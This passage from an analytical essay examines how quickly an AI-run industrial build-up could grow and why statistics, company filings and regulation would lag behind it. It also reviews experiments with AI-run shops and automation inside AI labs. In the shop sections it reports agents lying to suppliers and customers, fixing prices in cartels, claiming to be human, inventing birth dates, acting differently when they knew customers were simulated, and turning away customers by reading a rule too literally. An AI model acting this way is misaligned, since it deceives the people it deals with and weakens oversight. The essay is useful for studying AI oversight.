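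Other assumptions point to a shorter build-up. By the time machines could do every job, investors would probably already have built many more robot and machinery plants than exist today, leaving less to build. Forethought's researchers also expect AI to raise output by directing human workers before robots arrive, an effect Binder doesn't model.

### Queues for power equipment and chips

In today's power industry, buyers of turbines and transformers face backlogs of several years, which Binder's figures largely leave out. A later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives each industry its own building delay but excludes these backlogs, because they depend on the length of the queue rather than the time it takes to make a transformer. Binder's fastest set of delays also assumes that AI removes all regulatory and administrative waiting, which would include the wait for permission to connect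 a new plant to the grid.

Leaving out the queues makes sense for an economy that has been growing fast for years, since it would have built more transformer factories. But the build-up starts with today's queues, so half-year delays are probably too short for the first new power stations. The first factories could avoid part of the problem by generating their own electricity on site.

Avoiding fossil fuels would slow the start further. Binder calculates elsewhere in *The AI Industrial Explosion* that energy is the tightest bottleneck at current technology. If solar panels supplied the electricity, the power industry would need about 1.6 years to produce enough to replace its own equipment, counting everything its suppliers use, compared with about a month for today's mix of power sources.

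Chips are harder to judge because the 71-industry table combines all computers and electronics in one line. A shortage of memory chips or of plants to package finished chips would not show up in the model.

### How fast factories could turn out robots

Binder's model starts with almost no robots and passes 20 million around the fourth year. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) of the research organisation Epoch AI instead looked at how many robots the world makes now, how quickly factories have expanded in emergencies, and which parts would run out first.

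| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Doubling time, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |

The humanoid trend is the least reliable of these. Doubling from a few thousand robots is much easier than doubling from a few million, and most buyers so far have wanted them for research or publicity rather than for work. Four-legged robots are a better guide because people buy them for inspection and security.

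If robots became good enough for most manual jobs, demand for them would rise very suddenly. Denain and Rivière looked for precedents mainly in wars. American fighter production grew by 25% a year before the Second World War effort got under way and by 180% a year afterwards, a doubling time of about eight months. Growth in Soviet tank production rose from 32% a year to 91%. Artillery shell production in the United States and the European Union was roughly flat before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and grew by 70% a year afterwards.

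In the cases considered most comparable, the yearly growth factor became 1.4 to 2.2 times as large. This range excludes synthetic rubber, whose growth factor more than quadrupled because the United States had almost no such industry to begin with, and the small drones used in Ukraine, whose growth factor became only about 1.2 times as large. For robots, the range implies that output of four-legged machines could double every five to eight months, and output of arms, drones and wheeled robots every 10 to 16 months.

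Wartime governments could order car makers to build tanks, whereas robot makers would have to persuade suppliers with money. But the profits from replacing manual labour could be larger than anything a wartime government offered. The precedents could therefore overstate or understate the speed of the build-up, and Denain and Rivière don't say which is more likely.

New factories would take time to build, however profitable they were. Making 10 million humanoids a year would take about 20 times the floor space of Tesla's Texas factory, and between 40,000 and 120,000 workers to run the plants. With unlimited money, a Chinese robot plant could open six to nine months after work began, though 10 to 12 months is more usual. Western countries usually need at least two years for a new plant. Converting an old car factory is quicker. Ford took eight to ten months to convert its plant in Louisville,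 Kentucky. The earliest growth would therefore probably happen in China, where American and European regulators have no authority.

Most robot parts are plentiful, except precision reducers, the gear sets that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into slow, strong movement. A humanoid typically needs 20 to 40 of them, including about six planetary reducers. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, enough for only about 500,000 humanoids even if robot makers bought every one. That is still about 30 times the number built in 2025. Robots with very dexterous hands could need three times as many reducers or more.

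Reducer makers could expand fairly quickly, because their gears need precision of micrometres, not the nanometres of chipmaking, and can be made without clean rooms. Denain and Rivière think output could rise 10 to 30 times by 2030 if demand jumped. If capable robots arrived at the end of 2027, they consider production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. More than 15 million would require things to go unusually well.

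These figures fit Binder's 20 million reasonably well. If production reached 5 to 10 million a year after three years and doubled in the fourth, the world would have between 10 and 30 million humanoids by then. However, Binder's figure is for the United States alone, so the two estimates agree only if most of the world's robots went there, or if American factories used many other kinds of machine.

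Denain and Rivière leave out robots that help build robots, and assume ordinary human engineers and managers run the expansion. Their estimate is therefore good evidence only about the first few years. Once millions of capable robots existed, they could build factories and make reducers themselves, which is the process Binder's growth rate describes.

### How much warning people would get

In the simple model with 13% of GDP going into the build-up, total output grows by 7% in the first year, 11% in the second, 18% in the third, 27% in the fourth and 47% in the sixth. The American economy last grew by 7% in a year in 1984, so people would notice the change very early.

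A smaller start takes longer, but the build-up is much harder to notice. If only 0.1% of GDP goes in, the automated sector stays below 2% of the economy for six years and adds less than a percentage point to growth in any of them. It reaches 19% in the tenth year and matches the ordinary economy in size less than three years later. People get eight and a half more years than with the faster start, but for most of that time the automated sector is too small to show up in national totals, so only an overseer who counted automated firms separately could make good use of it.

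If half of GDP is reinvested and building takes half a year, energy output doubles in 4.3 years and then again in another 2.3. The table shows the growth during the lag in this scenario.

| Oversight lag | During the first doubling | During the second doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.04 | 1.08 |
| 1 year | 1.17 | 1.35 |
| 3 years | 1.62 | 2.47 |

An overseer who took a year to respond during the first doubling would have to respond in about six and a half months during the second to do equally well. These figures are averages, and because growth speeds up within each doubling, the earliest years would be easier to oversee than the first column suggests.

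The speed of the build-up would be a bigger problem for laws than for inspections. If a government took five years to pass and apply a rule on automated factories, and began on the first day of the build-up, energy output would be about two and a half times today's when the rule took effect. If it waited until output had doubled, and output kept doubling every 2.3 years, output would grow by a further factor of four and a half before the rule applied.

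Energy is also a poor early warning, because it doubles last. Machinery output would double within months of the start, so inspectors of machine makers would not have four slow years to adjust. The pump company sells to firms that are building factories, so its inspector would be among the first to fall behind. At that point, electricity use might have grown little more than it does in an ordinary investment boom.

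Later doublings could be faster. Binder's calculations assume today's production methods, but *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates an eventual doubling time of four to eight months if firms redesigned their factories for robots. Output would then grow by 30% to 70% before any response took effect, even if overseers had cut the lag to three months.

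## How far firms already run without people

The industrial build-up would start from whatever automated firms existed at the time. At the end of 2026, these are a handful of small shops and websites that researchers set up as experiments, and most have lost money. Among large firms, AI companies have gone furthest in handing their own work to AI, though people still run them.

"Automated" can mean different things in these cases. Sometimes AI does the tasks while people choose them and judge the results, as when a programmer asks for a piece of code and then tests it. Sometimes AI also decides what needs doing, assigns the work and accepts the result, even if people do the lifting and carrying. In principle, a firm could reach a point where no person could take over, because nobody there understood the work well enough or could do it fast enough.

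A firm can be at different levels of automation for different jobs. No driver could take over from a car's anti-lock brakes during a skid, but drivers still decide where the car goes. The pump company's overseers would have more to worry about if nobody could take over its purchasing or its plans for new plants.

### A fridge run by Claude

Anthropic and Andon Labs, a start-up that tests how AI systems behave, ran the best-documented of these experiments, *Project Vend* (2025). A version of Claude kept a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a fridge, some baskets and a tablet where customers paid. It searched for suppliers, chose the stock, set prices and answered customers on the office messaging system. People from Andon Labs filled the fridge and acted as the wholesaler without telling Claude.

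The shop lost money in its first months. Anthropic reports that when a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, the agent replied that it would keep the request in mind. The agent gave a 25% discount to Anthropic's employees, who were almost its only customers. When one of them questioned this, it announced an end to discount codes, then brought them back within days. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them, and for a while it directed payments to an account that didn't exist. Over one night and morning, it insisted that it was a person and promised to deliver orders wearing a blue blazer.

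Anthropic then switched to newer Claude models and gave the agent better tools, including a stock list that always showed what each item had cost. The business rarely had a losing week after that, and it opened branches in New York and London. One of the most useful changes was a simple rule that the agent look up prices and delivery times before making an offer.

Another change was to add a second agent as chief executive, which was supposed to make the shopkeeper stricter. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the chief executive approved about eight requests for lenient treatment for every one it refused, and refunds tripled. Anthropic notes that both agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots. Both were ready to sign a contract setting a price in advance for onions in January, a kind of deal that US law has banned since 1958, until an employee stepped in. A shop run from a fridge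 is a small test, but critics expect the same shared blind spots when AI auditors use the same model as the firms they audit.

People still delivered goods and stacked shelves. They also approved every purchase, because Anthropic had not given the agent a way to pay, and stepped in when customers manipulated it, which many tried to do for fun. Reporters at The Wall Street Journal quickly manipulated the agent too when their newsroom got a machine, according to Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026). Ordinary customers would probably try less hard, though a supplier with money at stake might try harder.

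### A shop, a café and fifteen websites

By August 2025, Andon Labs had put seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). AI agents made all the business decisions and could pay Andon Labs' staff to order and restock. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* that larger businesses followed within a year.

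Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, opened in April 2026 with a Claude-based agent called Luna as its manager. Luna chose the stock, prices, opening hours, suppliers and the two people who would work the till, according to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*. It spent about $13,000 in the first month. Some of that went on far too many candles, as Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) reported.

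Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a blog post in the name of its AI manager, Luna, describes the agent making dozens of decisions a day, most without human input. Luna turns to its human "Board" when a tool breaks or it is unsure about strategy. Because this is the agent's account of its own independence, the shop's first dismissal is better evidence. The worker had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that Luna had lost track of the lateness policy it had written. Luna issued warnings and eventually recommended dismissal, but people at Andon Labs reviewed the decision and carried it out, according to Pandey (2026), in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*. Pandey adds that such agents have trouble acting unless someone prompts them.

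Mona, an AI that runs on Google's Gemini, manages Andon Labs' café in Stockholm. It arranged the electricity and internet, advertised for staff, got a permit for outdoor tables and opened accounts with bakeries, while people made the coffee and food. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that by May the café had taken in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget. Some of that was the cost of setting up, but Mona had also bought 3,000 rubber gloves. Willison (2026) quotes the company as saying that Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café has no stove. Andon Labs thinks the model kept losing its record of earlier orders because it can process only a limited amount of text at once.

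An AI-run café in Stockholm was still losing money in November. Most days it made fewer than ten sales, and on many days running the AI cost at least as much as the café took in, according to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026). Ten customers a day wouldn't cover a human manager's wages either, so the café's main problem seems to be finding customers, which cheaper AI would not fix.

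Andon Labs also started four online radio stations, each with $20 and a different AI model in charge. The stations soon ran out of money. One sold a sponsorship for $45 and another announced sponsors that did not exist, according to AI Directory.

The most recent trial tested whether AI could start a business, not only run one. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, the strongest public models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each set up five online businesses. Each business had $1,000, a bank account and a debit card. They launched on 30 November and ran for 77 hours. All 15 lost money (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*).

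| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 1 | $128 | $256 |

These losses leave out the cost of running the models. Astra came first by doing very little. It read a rule about delivering within 24 hours so literally that it turned away paying customers. It also asked for human help 21 times, although the rules allowed none. Claude's best-selling business printed same-day funeral programmes. It made $338 from two sales but lost $503 overall, so it must have spent about $840. About 1.7% of the people who clicked on Claude's adverts bought something, compared with a typical 4% for businesses that people run.

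Few human founders make a profit in their first three days, so the losses are weak evidence of how these businesses would do over a year. The agents' mistakes are more informative. They seldom broke down, but they spent too much on advertising or read a rule in a way no shopkeeper would. An owner could easily miss mistakes like these in a firm that made thousands of sales.

### How agents behave in a simulation

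Andon Labs first tested AI shopkeepers in Vending-Bench, a simulated vending machine business. It measures whether a model can keep to a sensible plan over a long period. In a 2026 conference talk (slides in AI Engineer, 2026), the company described much harsher behaviour than anyone saw at the office fridge. Agents fixed prices with competitors, divided up markets, lied to suppliers, and lied to customers about refunds. Claude Fable 5 reasoned that it could profit by making a competitor dependent on it for supplies.

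Anthropic blamed many of the fridge's problems on Claude's training to be helpful, which made it act like a friend who wants to be nice. The simulated agents had the opposite fault. Newer models may be tougher, or they may act differently when they can tell that the people they deal with are simulated. The slides give some support to the second explanation, since Fable 5 cited its customers being simulated as a reason to skip a payment. The evidence from the real trial is mixed. Claude refused to enter a false birth date on a sign-up form, but Gemini made up birth dates twice and promised customers things it did not yet have.

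### Inside the AI companies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes at least three-quarters of their new code (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*). Anthropic's share passed 90% in September 2026, Infobae reported in October, citing the company's securities filing. These figures measure only the amount of code, so they don't show who decided what to build or who judged that it worked.

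Anthropic's estimate of how much research Claude "leads" comes closer to measuring management. Claude leads a piece of work if it does most of the work from a general request while a person supervises, corrects it and approves the result. By this definition, Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The research organisation Epoch AI devised the scale, but Anthropic applied it to its own work using ratings from its own models, so the estimate relies partly on Claude's ratings of itself.

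In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that staff gave them in October and that would take a person two to four hours, without any help. This was up from 23% in March. Success varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

Projects usually need many such tasks. If a project needed five, and agents succeeded at each 46% of the time independently of the others, they would finish the whole project unaided only about 2% of the time. At 79%, they would finish it about 31% of the time. The estimate covers only the tasks that staff chose to hand over. It could be too high for research as a whole, because people keep the work they don't trust agents to do. It could also understate the improvement since March, if staff have been giving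 agents harder work as the agents got better.

The companies' own figures are still more useful than benchmark scores for this purpose. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that good benchmark results may not carry over to real work, and that most benchmarks test software engineering but not the choice of which ideas to pursue.

It is less clear whether people at these companies could still take over. Anthropic says in its filing that engineers now contribute more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. An engineer who used to spend ten minutes a day reading new code would need at least seven and a half hours to read today's output at the same speed. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Another OpenAI researcher says that staff have to ask one copy of the model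 to read what another has produced. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding tool, places the company at a stage where people step in only when something looks wrong. In the next stage, Claude would start most of the agents itself.

These companies still employ many people who learned to program before AI could do it for them, so they could probably take the work back, though it would go much more slowly. That will get harder as those people leave or fall out of practice.

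### Factories with the lights off

Factories with almost no workers on the floor existed before modern AI. Fanuc, a Japanese company, has used robots to build other robots since 2001, in a plant that can reportedly run for up to 30 days without supervision. In the Dutch town of Drachten, Philips has used 128 robot arms to make electric razors. That factory is often said to have nine workers, all in quality control, but The New York Times reported in 2012 that it had several dozen on each shift. The smaller number may cover only the production line.

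Figures such as Fanuc's 30 days also measure only how long machines run unattended. They leave out the work of the engineers who programmed the machines, the crews who service them between runs, and the people who design the products, sell them or work for suppliers.

Older factory robots could run alone because they did the same thing every time. Binder explains that they could neither see nor think, so someone had to program every movement in advance, at great expense. That was worthwhile for making millions of identical razors, but it would suit the pump company badly if it often changed its designs or built a new plant every few months. AI is beginning to remove this limit, and robots can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes using ordinary cameras and simple grippers.

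In November 2026 the Shanghai company Agibot had six robots stock shelves and prepare food in a convenience store for 24 hours (Vending Times, *Agibot puts six robots through 24-hour convenience store test*, 2026). But Agibot staged the event to promote its own product, and viewers of the livestream couldn't see how much help the robots got off camera. A year of ordinary trading, with a count of every visit by a worker, would be much better evidence.

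### From these cases to a whole economy

The table places each case on the scale from AI doing tasks to nobody being able to step in. The last column is a rough judgement because nobody has tested it by switching the agents off.

| Case | Who does the work | Who manages it | Could people take over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office fridge | AI sells; people stock the shelves | Mostly AI, but people approve purchases | Yes, at once |
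| Andon Market and the café | Human staff | Mostly AI, with people as a backstop | Yes, within days |
| Fifteen online businesses | Mostly AI | Mostly AI | Yes, at once |
| AI companies | AI writes most of the code | Mostly people; at Anthropic, AI leads about a quarter of research | Probably, but far more slowly |
| Fanuc and Philips factories | Machines | People | They already make the decisions, but could not match the machines' speed |

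None of these businesses has automated both management and physical work, as a firm like the pump company would have to. AI manages the shops, but people do the physical work there. The factories use machines for the physical work but have human managers.

The shops also have unusually patient owners. Axel Backlund, who co-founded Andon Labs, says in *This San Francisco shop is run completely by an AI agent* (Leib, 2026) that the aim is to understand how AI models behave. An ordinary owner would probably have replaced Mona by the summer. So far the shops are evidence against the premise that firms without human managers take business from firms that keep them, but the evidence is weak, because better models and a few sensible rules took the office fridge from steady losses to mostly profitable weeks within a year. Binder compares watching Claude run a small store to watching a child run a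 lemonade stand, and expects the clumsiness to pass.

The AI companies are better evidence that competition pushes firms to automate, because they compete hard with each other and have automated very fast. But they are automating the work they know best. Their staff can test code by running it, while a pump maker would have to wait months to learn whether a new seal had failed. They can also afford a lot of AI. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth a day at list prices, which a café with ten customers could never pay for.

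The production web also depends on automated firms trading mainly with each other, and there is no real example of that yet. Andon Labs' café buys from ordinary wholesalers, and all 12 sales in the trial of online businesses came through Google adverts. The closest example is the simulation in which AI shopkeepers dealt with rivals and suppliers, and some of them formed cartels. If real firms did the same, competitors and customers would be much less able to restrain them, and oversight would depend more on regulators who could see what the agents were telling each other.

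## How late statistics, company reports and rules arrive

If automated firms came to trade mainly with each other, few people would see the trades as they happened. Officials would learn about them later from statistics and company filings, and would then need more time to write a new rule. Each step adds to the oversight lag, and official calendars show how long most of the steps take in the United States.

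### Quarterly figures, annual surveys and five-yearly tables

GDP is the quickest of the broad official measures. The first estimate for July to September 2026 came out on 29 October, according to *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026), and BEA revised it on 25 November. A third estimate adds GDP by industry. The one for April to June appeared on 30 September, as BEA (2026) had scheduled. A quarterly figure covers three months, so it is already about six weeks old on average when the quarter ends. The November revision came 102 days after the middle of its quarter, and an economy that doubled yearly would have grown by 21% in that time.

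The first estimate was quicker but less accurate. The revision shortened the economy's implied doubling time from about 21 years to about 16.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) also published output per hour for the same quarter in November. Productivity figures by industry take much longer. BEA (2026) and the BLS published their joint industry accounts for 2024 in April 2026.

Finer detail depends on annual surveys and tax returns, which firms can complete only after the year is over. BEA's *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026) shows how missing one deadline can delay data by a year. The Census Bureau began releasing its business survey for 2023 in the summer of 2025, but the detail BEA needed was not ready for that September's annual update and had to wait for the next one, on 30 September 2026. The same update added tax data for 2023, and no figures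 for 2024 were ready.

Every five years the Census Bureau also runs an economic census, which asks businesses for much more detail. Its *2022 Economic Census Release Schedule* lists January 2024 for the first national totals, May 2025 for figures on individual products, and April 2026 for the last tables. BEA then uses the census to update its detailed input-output tables. It published the 2017 tables, which Binder used, on 28 September 2023 (BEA 2023).

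BEA does not seem to have published detailed tables newer than the 2017 set. The multipliers in BEA's *RIMS II Online Order and Delivery System*, which estimate how much extra business a new road or factory brings to a region, date from May 2026 but still use the 2017 tables. BEA updates a smaller set of tables every September, but it puts all computers and electronics on a single line. BEA carries out a comprehensive update about every five years, most recently in 2023 (BEA 2025), so detailed tables for 2022 may not appear until about 2028.

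The table below counts each delay from the middle of the period covered. The last two columns show how many times larger an economy would be by the publication date.

| Figures | Period | Published | Age | Doubling in 35 years | Doubling in 1 year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, first estimate | Jul–Sep 2026 | Oct 2026 | 2.5 months | 1.00 | 1.15 |
| GDP, revised estimate | Jul–Sep 2026 | Nov 2026 | 3.4 months | 1.01 | 1.21 |
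| GDP by industry | Apr–Jun 2026 | Sep 2026 | 4.5 months | 1.01 | 1.30 |
| Productivity by industry | 2024 | Apr 2026 | 1.8 years | 1.04 | 3.5 |
| Annual survey data, once in GDP | 2023 | Sep 2026 | 3.25 years | 1.07 | 9.5 |
| Economic census, last tables | 2022 | Apr 2026 | 3.8 years | 1.08 | 14 |
| Detailed input-output tables | 2017 | Sep 2023 | 6.2 years | 1.13 | 76 |

People keep using the tables until new ones replace them, so the age of the data at publication understates the problem. The 2017 tables are now nine years old. An economy that doubles every 35 years would now be about a fifth larger than they show (2^(9/35) ≈ 1.2), and one that doubled every year would be 512 times as large (2^9).

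Nobody would make quite that mistake, because analysts would know the total from quarterly GDP long before. They could scale the old tables up to the right size, but the mix of industries would still be wrong. Machinery's share of output is about 15 times larger in Binder's fastest-growing economy than it is today, so the scaled-up tables would miss most of the machinery being made.

The age of the tables matters less for Binder's own calculation, which uses them to find how much steel goes into a crane, not how many cranes there are. The inputs needed to make a product change much more slowly than the size of an industry. Binder also ran the calculation on older American tables and found somewhat faster growth, so the result doesn't seem to depend on anything peculiar to 2017.

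### What companies have to report

American companies with publicly traded shares file a report within 40 or 45 days of the end of each of the first three quarters. Their audited annual report is due within 60 to 90 days of the end of the year, depending on the company's size. They have four business days to disclose certain events, such as a bankruptcy or a change of auditor.

Ordinary company reports may become less frequent. In May 2026 the SEC (2026), which regulates American securities markets, proposed letting companies file every six months instead of every quarter. An auditor would review the half-yearly accounts but not fully audit them. According to Mondaq's *Form 10-Q May Become Optional* (2026), the SEC took comments until 6 July and would then decide whether to adopt the change. Deloitte's *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies* notes that the change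 could affect how quickly investors get information and how often managers certify their controls over reporting.

If something goes wrong at a company on the first day of a quarter, and the company reports 40 days after the quarter ends, investors learn of it after about 131 days. By then, a company that doubles yearly is 28% larger. With half-yearly reports, investors would wait about 222 days and the company would be 52% larger. Half-yearly reports could also slow down other overseers, such as Soto and colleagues, who measure investment by the big technology companies from their quarterly filings.

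Most private companies publish no accounts. The pump company pays for its new plants out of its own earnings, so it has little reason to sell shares to the public. Apart from its safety filing, the government would mainly see its tax returns and its answers to surveys. Tax data for 2023 did not reach the national accounts until September 2026, and by then a company that doubled every year would have grown more than ninefold.

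### How long a new rule takes

The inspector could stop the pump company within a week because existing rules already covered harmful vapours. A new kind of hazard may need a new rule. A federal agency normally has to publish a proposal, invite and consider comments, publish a final rule, and then wait before enforcing it, usually at least 30 days, or 60 for a major rule. The comment period alone took two months for the SEC's proposal.

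Preparing a proposal can take much longer than these legal minimums. In 2012 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on the workplace safety regulator, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). It found that OSHA had taken more than seven years on average to develop and issue a safety standard between 1981 and 2010. The quickest took 15 months and the slowest 19 years. An economy that doubled yearly would grow 2.4-fold in 15 months and at least 128-fold in the average time.

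Growth factors multiply when one delay follows another, because

2^((L₁ + L₂)/T) = 2^(L₁/T) · 2^(L₂/T).

If officials first noticed a problem through the accounts of productivity by industry, an economy that doubled every year would already be 3.5 times larger. If they then wrote a rule as fast as OSHA ever had, the economy would be about eight times larger when they issued it. At OSHA's average speed, it would be more than 400 times larger.

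OSHA is a slow example, partly because it has to persuade courts that each standard is feasible. It can act faster by issuing an emergency standard that takes effect at once, though it has rarely done so since the 1980s, or by enforcing employers' general duty to keep workplaces safe when no specific standard covers a hazard. AI could help agencies gather evidence and read comments faster, but the waits required by law would remain. Laws that already gave regulators broad powers over automated factories would avoid most of this delay, since officials would only have to apply them.

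### Why prompt figures could still mislead

Even same-day statistics could give a poor picture of an economy run by AI. Korinek and McKelvey (2026) explain in *Measuring the AI Economy*, a Bank of Canada working paper, that official tables record AI activity under many headings, including data processing, cloud computing, software publishing and professional services, so nobody can see the sector as a whole.

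Most AI output is also an intermediate good, something firms use up in making other products. GDP counts only final products, to avoid counting the same value twice. If the pump company pays for an AI system to negotiate its contracts, that spending enters GDP only as part of the price of the pumps.

Price indices can also understate growth when prices fall very fast. Statisticians calculate real growth by dividing spending by a price index, which they try to adjust for changes in quality. Even for a product like computer chips, an index rarely falls by 20% or 30% a year. Korinek and McKelvey estimate that AI output of a given quality gets about 94% cheaper each year, so a dollar buys roughly 16 times as much as it did a year earlier. An index that falls by only 30% would miss most of that increase.

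Their own estimate of AI production starts with the electricity that American AI data centres use. They combine this with the power each type of chip draws to work out how many hours the chips ran, then multiply those hours by the hourly price of renting a chip. They assume that half of this computing runs AI models for users, which is called inference, and that the other half goes to training and research.

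The quality adjustment for inference uses prices on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. The cheapest model at a given level of performance gets about 97% cheaper per token, or word fragment, each year. But answers to benchmark questions also get about 2.2 times longer each year, so the price per answer falls by 94%. The adjustment for training uses an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given performance falls by about two-thirds a year.

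Korinek and McKelvey also calculate an "AI GDP". They imagine all data centres and AI laboratories on an island that buys electricity and labour from the mainland. AI GDP is the value of the island's final products minus what it buys. In 2025 the island produced about $110 billion of training and $164 billion of AI services, and bought about $23 billion of electricity and labour.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
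|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI computing | $37 billion | $90 billion | $219 billion |
| Computing done, measured in Nvidia H100 chips | 1.1 million | 3.4 million | 10.7 million |
| AI GDP at current prices | $42 billion | $102 billion | $251 billion |
| AI GDP adjusted for quality (2023 = 100) | 100 | 2,700 | 74,445 |

At the 2025 rate, spending on AI computing doubles in a little over nine months, already faster than the pump company grows. A revised GDP estimate arrives 102 days after the middle of the quarter, and by then the spending is about 28% higher. Quality-adjusted production grew about 24-fold each year. At that rate it doubles in under three months and would be about 2.4 times larger after the same 102 days.

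The spending and computing figures are more solid than the quality adjustment, because Korinek and McKelvey reached similar totals from separate data on chip sales. The adjustment relies on benchmark scores, and they acknowledge that the link between these scores and economic value is uncertain. If last year's best model becomes 16 times cheaper, its users don't get 16 times as much useful work done. Korinek and McKelvey also had little evidence on companies' profit margins or how they divide their computing between inference and training. Korinek wrote the paper as a university professor and a fellow of a Washington think tank, but also works at the Anthropic Institute.

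Korinek and McKelvey don't argue that GDP is badly wrong today. Even if every improvement in AI had passed straight into final products, real growth would have been at most 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025. Researchers who checked similar complaints about the internet found that official figures missed some output, but too little to explain why productivity had slowed. Korinek and McKelvey expect AI to be different if it replaces workers, because the internet could raise output only through people who had limited time to use it.

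An industrial explosion would be easier to see in the statistics than growth in AI services, because robots, machine tools and factories count as investment, which is part of final output and already shows up promptly. Rainey reported that spending on computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 37.4% in the October estimate. So the firms' output would be more visible than the AI systems running them. But if robots became cheaper as quickly as Davidson and Hadshar expect, statisticians would have trouble measuring their prices too.

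The gap could matter for government budgets well before that. Korinek and McKelvey warn that a finance ministry making ten-year projections from ordinary data would underestimate the chance that wage-tax revenue falls. It also couldn't tell how much a tax on AI would raise, because nobody publishes official figures for the size of the tax base.

### Surveys, payrolls, payments and power meters

Some sources are much faster than the national accounts. Every two weeks the Census Bureau surveys about 200,000 businesses from a group of 1.2 million, according to Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026). In results up to 22 October 2026, averaged over six surveys, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees had used AI in the previous two weeks, compared with 23.8% of firms with 20 to 49 employees. The bureau broadened its question in November 2025, so these figures can't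 be compared with earlier ones.

This survey would be a poor guide to automated firms because it records whether a firm uses AI but little about how much. It also groups firms by number of employees. The pump company, with nineteen employees, would appear among small businesses even if it owned forty plants, and a firm with no employees would not appear at all.

Payroll records have the same weakness. Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) launched a set of AI indicators in June, including one made with the research arm of ADP, which runs payrolls for other firms. Such data can quickly show whether employers are hiring fewer people, but not how fast a firm with hardly any payroll is growing.

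Card payment data is available within days but mostly covers household purchases, whereas automated firms would mostly buy from each other. Banks see transfers between firms but often not what the money paid for, and in Critch's story the firms stop using banks altogether.

Electricity use is harder to avoid, and the US Energy Information Administration publishes hourly demand on the grid. Korinek and McKelvey's method shows how much an analyst can work out from power use. However, grid data would miss factories that generated their own electricity, and in Binder's model of the build-up, energy use rises too late to give much warning.

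Brookings' *Counting AI* proposes an index based on the usage that AI companies already record for billing. These companies would convert the usage into a common unit and report totals by industry and region, without naming customers. The index could capture the pump company, which buys a lot of AI even though it employs few people. It would miss firms that ran openly available models on their own computers, unless those firms reported their usage too. The index also depends on AI companies sharing their data. The proposal leaves the technical standards to the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

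### What the statistical agencies are doing

BEA is trying to measure the AI sector separately. Its director, Arora (2026), promised in June to publish experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy before the end of the year. In a research summary, BEA's Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak (2026) set out how the standard national accounts could cover AI production, including which industries are involved and how many people they employ. In the autumn, BEA (2026) still described the statistics as planned. It now calls them statistics on "super intelligence", because a presidential order in September told government departments to use that term instead of AI.

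The agency has also sped up some existing releases. Data on the American operations of foreign multinationals came out in July 2026 instead of November, and quarterly GDP by state now comes out with the third national estimate. BEA is using AI to estimate regional figures sooner and to spot errors. These changes save weeks or months, but the longest delays in the calendar last years.

Federal Reserve staff have instead assembled indicators that already exist. Besides company investment, Soto and colleagues track monthly spending on building data centres, American semiconductor production and the export prices of Korean memory chips. They point out that technology companies increasingly lease data centres, so the companies' own investment figures may miss a growing share of the build-out. In another Federal Reserve study, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues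 (2026) found only small effects on jobs and productivity so far. They had finished most of the analysis in June, before growth sped up in the third quarter.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) last published its consumer price index for legal services for September 2024. It kept sending unpublished values to the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), but these fell below BLS quality standards and showed swings that BEA couldn't confirm, so BEA has switched to another index. During the government shutdown of autumn 2025, the Census Bureau collected and processed no data in October. According to the Census Project's *Census Bureau Recovery Plan for Economic Indicators Post-Shutdown* (2025), the bureau could not start on November's figures until it had finished the earlier months. BLS never published an overall consumer price index for October because it had not collected the prices. Economic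 Innovation Group's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) argues that the agencies need more investment before they can answer the main questions about AI.

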